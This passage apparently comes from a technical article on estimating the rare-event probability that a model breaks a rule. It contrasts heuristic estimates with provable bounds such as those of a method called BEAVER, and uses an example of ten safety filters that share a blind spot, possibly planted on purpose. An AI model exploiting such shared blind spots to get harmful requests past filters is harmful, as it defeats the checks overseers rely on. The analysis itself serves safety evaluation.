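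Comparisons like this need a reliable value for the true probability, which usually comes from a far larger random sample. Researchers can therefore test the estimates only on outputs common enough to appear several times in such a sample. For rarer outputs, they have to assume the method stays accurate.

Suppose a harmful request has to get past ten filters, and each filter misses 1% of such requests. If the filters fail independently, the probability that all ten miss the same request is 10⁻²⁰. But if they share a blind spot that covers one request in a million, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. Without assuming independence, one can prove only that the probability is at most 1%, because all ten can't miss a request more often than any one of them does. That bound is also far from the true probability, but it is valid even if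 someone planted the blind spot on purpose. BEAVER's limits on the probability that a response breaks a rule are valid in the same sense. A heuristic estimate gives no such limit, and its error goes unnoticed until someone discovers the blind spot.
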